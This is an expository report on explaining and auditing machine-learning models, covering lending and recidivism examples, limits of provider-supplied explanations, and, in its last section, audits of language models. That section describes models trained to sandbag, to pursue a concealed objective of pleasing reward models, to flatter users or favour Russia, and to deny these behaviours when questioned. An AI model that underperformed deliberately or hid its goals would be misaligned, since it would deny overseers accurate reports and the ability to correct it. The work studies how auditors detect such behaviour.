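An anchor is a rule that almost always leads to the same decision, whatever the values of the other features. For the lender, it might be "if income is below €2,500 and debts are above €10,000, the network refuses". Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding conditions that are true of the applicant. For each candidate rule, it generates applications that satisfy the conditions but vary in other ways, queries the network, and measures how often the decision stays the same. It stops when that share reaches a set level, such as 95%, and favours rules that cover many applicants. The applicant learns which facts were enough to produce the decision, but not how much they would have to change to reverse it.

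Counterfactual explanations answer that question by finding a small change that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets this up as a search for an altered application x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises inputs far from x. In practice, the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

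The answer depends on how the analyst measures distance. The paper suggests dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation, measured as the median distance from its median, and adding up the results. Take the applicant who scored 490 on the lender's scorecard and needed 500. Suppose the typical variation is €800 for monthly income, €5,000 for debts and two years for time in the job.

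- €200 more income: 200 / 800 = 0.25
- €2,000 less debt: 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.40
- one more year in the job: 1 / 2 = 0.50

The method's answer would therefore be to earn €200 more a month, though the applicant might find it much easier to wait a year. The paper recommends giving people several different counterfactuals, since a single one may involve something they can't change.

Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination. The paper tested a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Race was coded as 0 for White and 1 for Black, but the search at first returned invalid values such as 0.3. After a correction, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to White, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was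 irrelevant. For example, the advice about €200 of income doesn't mention postcode, even though moving house would also have got the applicant approved.

### Queries, gradients and purpose

The methods differ in the access they need.

| Method | Explains | Output | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Whole model | A curve for one feature | Queries |
| Global surrogate | Whole model | A simple imitation and its fidelity | Queries |
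| LIME | One decision | A few weighted features | Queries |
| Kernel SHAP | One decision | A contribution from each feature | Queries |
| Deep SHAP | One decision | Approximate contributions from each feature | Weights and activations |
| Anchors | One decision | An if-then rule | Queries |
| Counterfactuals | One decision | A changed input with a different result | Queries, or gradients for a faster search |

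Deep SHAP needs fewer queries because it calculates contributions for small parts of a neural network and passes them backwards through its layers. Other methods use gradients to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the result. Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "flute" on the same picture.

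Several of the methods that require only query access to the model still depend on realistic inputs. For example, an auditor who can query the lender's network but has no real loan applications can't draw a trustworthy partial dependence curve.

All of these query-only methods run a planned batch of queries and summarise the results for a reader, so they are hard to distinguish mathematically from probing experiments. When Lighthouse Reports set everyone's Dutch proficiency to poor and then to good, it calculated two points of a partial dependence curve. Lundberg and Lee place quantitative input influence, which Datta and colleagues designed for auditing, in the same family as SHAP.

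Auditing a model and explaining a decision differ in their purpose and in who runs the queries. An auditor runs queries to test a claim about the model and chooses cases that might disprove it. A lender that runs the same calculation to write a refusal letter is explaining a decision, and it chooses the method, the comparison group and the results it sends.

### Models that people can follow from the start

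Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build an interpretable model instead of explaining a complex one afterwards. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, so the explanation is always accurate.

Her main example is the short rule list that matches COMPAS's accuracy on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check their prediction in seconds, and can see that the list uses sex and object to that.

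A training program found these rules by minimising:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

Interpretable models also make it easier to find mistakes in the data. Sankaran describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because they had died less often, but this was because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the model to send them home could have killed some of them. The researchers could see the asthma term and remove it.

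Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from a model anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The lender could easily meet this weaker requirement by training a scorecard on the same loan records and publishing the accuracy of both models.

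### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) accept in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate, but argue that restricting developers to them is "often a severe limitation".

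Evidence from lending is mixed on whether interpretable models perform worse than complex ones. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUROC points (0.03 to 0.05). In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) studied loans from the platform Lending Club. They used SHAP to pick the 10 most useful features of a complex model, then trained interpretable models on those features alone. The interpretable models performed comparably to the complex model with 88.5% fewer features.

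One of the interpretable models was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values, like a scorecard in which the points don't have to rise in a straight line. It can also include terms for pairs of features.

TabArena, a benchmark of prediction problems on tables of data, gives a broader comparison. It ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one beats the other. A standard random forest, which combines many decision trees, is fixed at 1,000 (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The table shows results that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported in October 2026 for 38 classification datasets. The last column shows how much switching to the best method for each dataset could reduce the error, on average.

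| Method | Type | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Interpretable if small | 1,070 | 32.1% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| LightGBM | Hundreds of decision trees | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| LimiX-2 | Large pretrained neural network | 1,929 | 4.1% |

On these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about two-thirds of datasets, but usually not by much. This fits Rudin's argument fairly well, since boosted trees like LightGBM were among the strongest methods when she wrote in 2018. LimiX-2 should beat an EBM on about 97% of datasets, and by a wider margin. Interpretable models seem to have fallen further behind on tabular data with the arrival of large pretrained networks.

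Rudin argues that comparisons on fixed datasets miss the main advantage of interpretable models: they help people spot and fix problems in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a lender would have to try several on its own records before concluding that it needs a neural network.

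### Whether explanations help people

An explanation should help people predict what a model will do or notice when it is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. After seeing ten of its predictions, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that saw the predictions again without explanations, but the change is large.

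Ordinary users have a harder time. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people an EBM that predicted hourly bike rentals, trained on too little data so that it made visible mistakes. Participants studied its curves, practised on 16 cases with feedback, and then predicted rentals for new cases. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour (guessing would give 20%) and identified where it went wrong 33% of the time (guessing would give 17%).

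Participants learned something, but after more than an hour with a model designed to be understandable, they still missed two-thirds of its weak spots. Because everyone saw the explanations, some of the improvement may have come from the feedback or from knowing that few people cycle in a storm. Half the participants could also ask a chatbot about the explanations, but they did no better than those with a written list of questions and answers.

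Explanations can increase confidence much more than understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could well be due to chance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. Both studies used explanations written by language models, so their results may not carry over to SHAP or LIME.

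Studies disagree about whether feature-based explanations improve people's decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several in which explanations made people more accurate, but also one on predicting incomes in which people tended to rely too much on the model when it was wrong. Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences between the tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and found that the explanations told them almost nothing they couldn't work out for themselves. By contrast, LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier helped because the students could recognise snow as a bad reason as soon as it was pointed out. A loan applicant who reads that postcode contributed 0.125 has no such obvious way to tell whether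 the model is wrong.

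## Can an auditor rely on explanations supplied by the model's owner?

A lender that refuses a loan usually writes the explanation for the refusal. It might offer similar explanations to an auditor, perhaps in place of access to the model. Each explanation, if true, could save the auditor many queries. But the lender has an interest in making its model look good, so an auditor has little reason to trust an explanation that they cannot check.

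Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, set out the case against relying on such explanations. They consider post-hoc explanations of single decisions, from methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, for models that work on tables of data. Their argument has four steps:

1. The provider and the person questioning the decision have opposed interests. An applicant may want to use the explanation to show that a refusal was discriminatory, so the lender gains from an explanation that nobody can challenge.
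2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so no explanation is uniquely correct.
3. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. It can therefore pick a convenient explanation from many defensible ones.
4. To check that an explanation matches the model at all, an auditor has to query the model. An auditor who can do that can test the decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation.

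Researchers have repeatedly shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations. Even without manipulating them, a lender could apply standard methods correctly and choose the result it likes best.

### Many defensible answers

Explanation methods depend on choices that the model doesn't determine. For example, Shapley values split the joint effect of income and postcode equally between them, although nothing in the model requires an equal split. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, in which a program sorts data into groups. Researchers can rule out absurd groupings, but they can't show that one of two sensible groupings is the correct one.

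The provider has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues looked at German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 features for each loan applicant. With a common type of black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning a particular feature could probably find a counterfactual that leaves it out.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a dataset of diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest were about equally accurate (71% and 74%) and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when they agreed on a patient, their SHAP values could differ. On the German Credit dataset, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. This was one simple experiment on a typical applicant, so the share may not hold elsewhere.

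SHAP and some other methods compare a loan applicant with a reference group. Whether a €12,000 debt counts for or against the applicant depends on the group's average debt, so a lender that chooses the group could present the same debt as a reason for refusing the loan or as a point in the applicant's favour.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on the same models. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit dataset, possibly because it has more features. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

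Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. In a separate study, they showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects to some of these comparisons because many of the methods calculate different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". Bordt and colleagues anticipated this objection and say that the difference is their point. An expert who knows what each method measures can make sense of both results, but an applicant sees only the one the lender selected.

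More recent evidence suggests that the choice of model affects explanations in many datasets. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models with the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the SHAP rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. Thackshanaramana also argues that more data would not remove this disagreement where features interact.

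Both explanations may be true despite these results. Two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and SHAP may describe both correctly. But a lender with two equally accurate models could deploy the one whose explanations look better.

### Checking explanations against decisions

Suppose a consumer group cannot access the lender's model but persuades many applicants to share their details and the decisions and explanations they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out when such a group could check the explanations.

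They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that should match the model inside it. The region might cover incomes from €2,600 to €3,000 and debts from €10,000 to €14,000, with the rule that the model refuses everyone there. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the group finds 40 other applicants in this region and the lender approved 6 of them, the estimated local loss is 6/40, or 0.15.

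The group then estimates how many applicants received a bad explanation, meaning one whose local loss is at or above a chosen threshold, γ. How much data this takes depends on the explanations' locality, λ, which is the share of the population inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound:

n > c / (ε × λ^(1 − c′ε))

Here n is the number of applicants, c and c′ are constants, and ε is the larger of two small errors that the group permits, ε₁ in the threshold and ε₂ in the final estimate. When ε is small, the number of applicants needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer applicants than this, any auditing procedure will fail at least a third of the time on some combination of model and explanations.

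They also describe a procedure that works with enough data. It divides the applicants into two sets and uses the decisions in the second to check the explanations in the first. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs a number of applicants on the order of:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so large regions make explanations checkable and tiny ones don't.

Regions tend to be tiny when a model has many features. Suppose an explanation applies only to people who resemble the applicant in every feature, and half the population is similar enough in each one. If the features are independent, each feature halves the share of the population in the region. The table shows how many applicants the group would need for the expected number in the region to be 100.

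| Features that must be similar | Share of people in the region | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 400 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1,600 |
| 10 | about 0.1% | about 102,000 |
| 20 | about 0.0001% | about 105 million |

For the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's fraud model, the number of people needed would have 97 digits. Real features are correlated, so real regions would usually contain more people than this calculation implies. A rule that mentions only two features also covers a large region because it leaves the other features free. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore think people can check anchors on tables with few features. LIME is harder to check because it describes the model near the applicant, and "near" usually involves every feature.

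They also give an example in which no good explanation can have a large region. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth.

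The spheres are artificial and the lower bound describes a worst case, so a consumer group might do better with a particular lender. The results also don't cover SHAP, which doesn't provide a region or a local rule. A successful check would show only that the rule matches the model nearby, so the explanation could still mislead in other ways.

The consumer group's main disadvantage is that it cannot choose its applicants. An auditor with black-box access can invent 100 realistic applications inside the region and submit them all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that auditors need more access to check explanations of complex models.

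### What truthful explanations can save

Bordt and colleagues go further and say that explanations are "useless" once an auditor can query the model. That seems too strong if the explanations are true. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing only that feature can change the decision. The provider answers each query with a decision and a truthful explanation.

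Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in the feature, as in a paired test. If the feature changes the decision in 5% of pairs, the auditor needs 59 pairs, or 118 queries, for a 95% chance of finding at least one pair with different decisions.

If a model is linear, an auditor who receives counterfactual explanations needs only one query to check whether it uses a particular feature. Suppose the model adds 3 points per unit of income and subtracts 4 per unit of debt, and the auditor wants to know whether it also uses the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. An applicant falls 25 points short. The closest application that reaches the cut-off has 3 more units of income and 4 fewer of debt, which adds 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 points. In a linear model, the smallest change that reaches the cut-off alters each feature in proportion to its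 weight. The default rate stays the same in the counterfactual, so its weight must be zero.

The one-query test works only if the provider measures distance in a straight line. The counterfactual method described earlier instead adds up the changes in each feature, and its result for the applicant with 490 points was to earn €200 more and change nothing else. An auditor who applied the test to that result would wrongly conclude that debts don't affect the score. Yadav and colleagues assume that both sides agree on the method before the audit starts and that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses.

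Anchors help less reliably. An auditor can treat every application that fits an anchor as already answered, which supplies extra data without extra queries. But in the worst case, the anchor covers only applications that give the auditor no new information. The auditor then needs on the order of d × log(2c/ε) queries, where d is the number of features, c is a constant for a given d and ε is the permitted error. This is about as many as learning the model without explanations would take. Typical anchors did much better in an experiment on the Adult income data, where the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights equally well.

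For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. If the feature appears on a path, the model uses it. If it doesn't, the auditor changes another feature on the path to explore a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower:

| Data, feature and depth of tree | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
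|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, gender, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area, 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These savings are large, but a decision path is part of the model. A provider that discloses one with every answer gradually reveals the tree, which is closer to granting grey-box access than to writing a refusal letter.

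### If the provider might be lying

All of these savings depend on the lender's honesty. If the lender answers every query from a model other than the one it uses, with matching explanations, the auditor cannot tell from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead. Cryptographic proofs can also help. *ExpProof* (2025) presents a method for proving that a provider computed an explanation correctly, but the method cannot show that the model itself is trustworthy.

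A lender might instead return correct decisions with false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. The auditor can then test the explanations, but this uses up the queries that they were supposed to save. To check an anchor's claimed precision, the auditor draws applications that fit the rule and counts how often the decision stays the same. The chance that this estimate is wrong by Δ or more is at most:

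2 × e^(−2Δ²n)

This guarantee requires 738 queries for one anchor to keep the error below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Random pairs needed only 118 queries to detect a feature that matters in 5% of cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without anchors when the provider is likely to lie.

Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, because a single query shows whether the altered application gets a different decision. But it can be very hard to show that no closer counterfactual exists, and the one-query result for linear models depends on having the closest one.

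An auditor can also give the provider a reason to be truthful. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines an auditor who can check only some of the factors behind a decision. If the explanation determines which factors the auditor checks, the provider can gain by leaving one out. For example, a lender that never mentions postcodes might never be checked for using them. The paper proposes reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen regardless of what the provider reports, which removes the incentive to omit factors without adding checks.

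Experiments on five language models and four benchmarks were consistent with this. The models didn't reliably work out the incentives on their own, but they followed them once the rules were explained. A lender might not react the same way, but the precaution takes very little effort.

### When the auditor computes the explanations

The conflict of interest mostly disappears when the auditor runs the explanation method, although the provider has still chosen the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but their main concern is who designs and runs them. An auditor could commit to a method, settings and reference group before seeing any results, much as medical researchers register trials in advance.

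The auditor can also investigate disagreements between explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that the two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat unknown features. The auditor then measures how much of the difference is random error by comparing each result with one computed from more samples. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement. A provider's letter would rarely contain enough information to carry them out.

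Even a perfectly computed explanation may reveal nothing about how the model treats other people. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, compare two sets of models:

- F_predict: every model of the relevant type that gives this applicant the same output;
- F_explain: every model in F_predict that also fits the explanation.

An explanation is informative if, on some random samples of other applicants, the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of outputs than those in F_predict. Otherwise, the explanation rules out no pattern of outputs for the other applicants in a sample.

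In a version of the paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values, anchors that allow exceptions, and counterfactuals that need not be the closest are all uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. All three become informative when the depth is limited. Collecting many explanations doesn't help with unlimited trees, because such a tree can satisfy any finite number of explanations and still treat the other people in a sample in any way.

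A counterfactual explanation might be that an applicant would have been approved with €200 more income. If the network can be arbitrarily irregular, it might approve at €200 more and refuse at €210 more. But if the applicant knows that this is the closest approved application, they also know that any smaller change would have led to a refusal. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods don't guarantee the closest counterfactual.

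This is consistent with XAudit's one-query result, where the auditor knows that the model is linear and that the counterfactual is the closest one. A provider could make its explanations more useful by also disclosing how complex the model is or how stable its decisions are, but the auditor would have to check that disclosure too.

The theorems are less damaging to audits than they first appear, because they cover only what someone can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave very probable conclusions to future research. Auditors routinely accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. A pattern across 1,000 explanations could still be good evidence, but the auditor would need to test it on new queries.

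### When both sides want the same thing

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial settings. They think explanations can be useful for debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medicine. For example, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants to help the doctors who use it.

An explanation can lack important information even when the owner means well. The theorems of Günther and colleagues apply equally to a cooperative provider. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a disease caused by smoking. If the model's data include age and blood pressure but not smoking, an honest explanation may name age instead.

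Explanations work better in debugging because developers can treat them as hints. When LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a developer could test the idea on photos of wolves without snow, and would have lost an afternoon if the hint was wrong. A doctor with a patient waiting often can't run that kind of test. Being able to check an explanation therefore seems to matter at least as much as sharing interests with whoever supplies it. An auditor can also treat a provider's explanations as hints, using them to decide which queries to send first.

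### Changing a decision and contesting it

A refused applicant may want advice on how to get approved next time, which researchers call recourse. Here the lender's interests are closer to the applicant's, since it profits from customers who repay. The advice has to work but needn't identify the one true reason for the refusal, and the applicant can test it by following it and applying again.

The lender can still choose which advice to give, and some of the more than 100 counterfactuals will suit the applicant much better than others. The finding on German Credit also suggests that the advice could easily fail if the lender replaces its boosted trees with a logistic regression while the applicant is paying off debts. The applicant would need the lender to promise to honour the advice, which no explanation method can ensure.

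Contesting a refusal is harder. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish it from recourse in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant who contests a refusal believes it was wrong and wants the lender to reverse it. They prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors give weak grounds for contesting a decision, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of approval. That is suspicious, but it shows only that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near this applicant, so the refusal could still be right.

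Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence. The lender may have used wrong information, such as a debt owed by someone with the same name. The applicant may have relevant evidence that the model did not use. Or equally good models may give different answers in the case. If the lender trains 100 equally good networks and 35 of them would approve the applicant, then at least 35 of the 100 must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. The applicant can reasonably ask why the lender relied on a network that rejected the application.

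None of this evidence comes from a standard explanation. To help people find errors in their data, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let applicants see the information the lender used. Applicants would also get a small amount of black-box access, enough to query the model with a limited number of corrected versions.

An explanation of the model would not always be enough to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that contesting one also depends on legal safeguards. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant needs to know how the officer used the score as well as how the model produced it.

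## Does looking inside a model find what questioning it misses?

An auditor who can't rely on the provider's explanations can look for evidence in the model itself, by reading its activations or retraining it. Providers are reluctant to allow this, so it matters what such access adds to questioning the model. Results from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict. In some experiments, auditors did no better than chance until they saw the network's internals, while in others they did as well or better by asking the model questions.

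### Detectors

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers called activations. A detector is a small model that an auditor trains to read one property from those numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one research team built a detector for truth. The team ran a language model on statements they knew to be true or false, saved the activations from its middle layers, and trained a simple classifier on them to predict which statements were true. The classifier was right on 94% of test statements.

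The simplest detectors use logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average, over all examples, of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

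where y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether activations in the lender's neural network indicate which applicants were born abroad. The auditor reads just two activations, which are 2 and 1 for one applicant. If the detector's weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and its constant is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. To train this detector, the auditor needs the activations and birthplaces of many applicants.

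Detectors that read a model's activations can identify lies that look the same as honest answers in a transcript. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so an auditor who reads the same denial from both has to guess which model is lying. The activation detector separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. An auditor might still expose the goal by asking about other things.

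A detector can also learn the wrong property, because true answers in most training data differ from false ones in other ways too. For example, they are usually more likely and usually follow instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published detectors on data that reversed these links. In one test, the task was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the possible replies were "(13)" and "[11]". A detector that has learned to spot disobedience instead of falsehood will call the correct answer a lie. In another test, the model played a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. In a third, the prompt contained examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

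Each of the eight detectors failed at least one of these tests. The problem seems to lie in their training data rather than their linear design, because a new linear detector passed all three tests after training on examples in which the true answer sometimes broke an instruction. An auditor can therefore correct for a misleading link in the training data, but only one the auditor has thought of.

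### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor can train a detector only for a property they already suspect, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without labels or a particular property in mind. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as a method that breaks a network's activations into a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature is meant to correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a listed postcode or a mention of government regulation.

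*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) uses one to audit a network that runs auctions. Its two steps are:

z = TopK(ReLU(Enc(h)))

ĥ = Dec(z)

The encoder, Enc, turns the activations h into a longer list of numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the largest values. From these, the decoder, Dec, builds ĥ, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts both the encoder and decoder to make ĥ as close as possible to h. In the auction network, 64 activations became 512 possible features, of which at most 32 could be active at once. A person, or often another language model, then labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

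To train the autoencoder, the auditor needs the activations for many inputs and enough computing power. Checking the result is harder, because nobody knows what the true features of a language model are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder tested found only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations.

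The same paper measured how easily autoencoder features could be interpreted. Random baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. A feature with a sensible label therefore gives an auditor only a lead to follow up with queries.

### Retraining

An auditor who is allowed to retrain a model can see whether its performance on a task jumps, which may reveal a dormant ability. Developers may take weeks or months to find the right settings for retraining, so Casper and colleagues recommend also giving auditors the provider's code and documentation.

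Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in a game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five language models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to find those two. Using transcripts, prompts and detectors, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not deliberately underperforming. After the organisers allowed retraining, it classified two correctly.

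Retraining was still the most useful method. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But retraining sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in performance doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, so an auditor has to know which task to demonstrate. The detectors correctly flagged one of the underperforming models but also flagged harmless quirks. The game had only one auditing team and a few models, so it can't give reliable error rates for any of these methods.

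### The search for a hidden objective

Taylor and colleagues took the idea for their game from one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Marks's group trained a language model to please the automatic scoring systems used in AI training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed.

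The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, and the other team had neither, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains their success. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, write that teams used sparse autoencoders as one of several techniques. Reading the training documents might have been enough to find the objective. One team's failure is also weak evidence that queries could never have found it.

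AuditBench repeats this kind of search on a larger scale, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic language model, as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of the same model, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or flattering every user. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

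Some tools gave the auditor unusual ways to question the model. The auditor could have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, write the user's next message instead of its own, or start its reply with words the auditor chose. In the most successful versions, a helper model produced many such prompts at once. Other tools read or altered the model's activations.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
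|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixed openings for replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best questioning tools outperformed every tool that used the model's internals. Without a helper model, though, those three tools did no better than ordinary chat. They also require the provider to let the auditor control the format of the conversation, which a chat window doesn't allow.

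How much internal tools helped depended heavily on how researchers had implanted the behaviour. Half the models had learned it from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. In document-trained models with the milder training against confession, internal tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In conversation-trained models they made almost no difference, and in models with the tougher training against confession they made the auditor slightly worse. Sheshadri and colleagues got the idea of training on documents from Marks's group, so the original game may have used a type of model that is unusually easy to read from inside.

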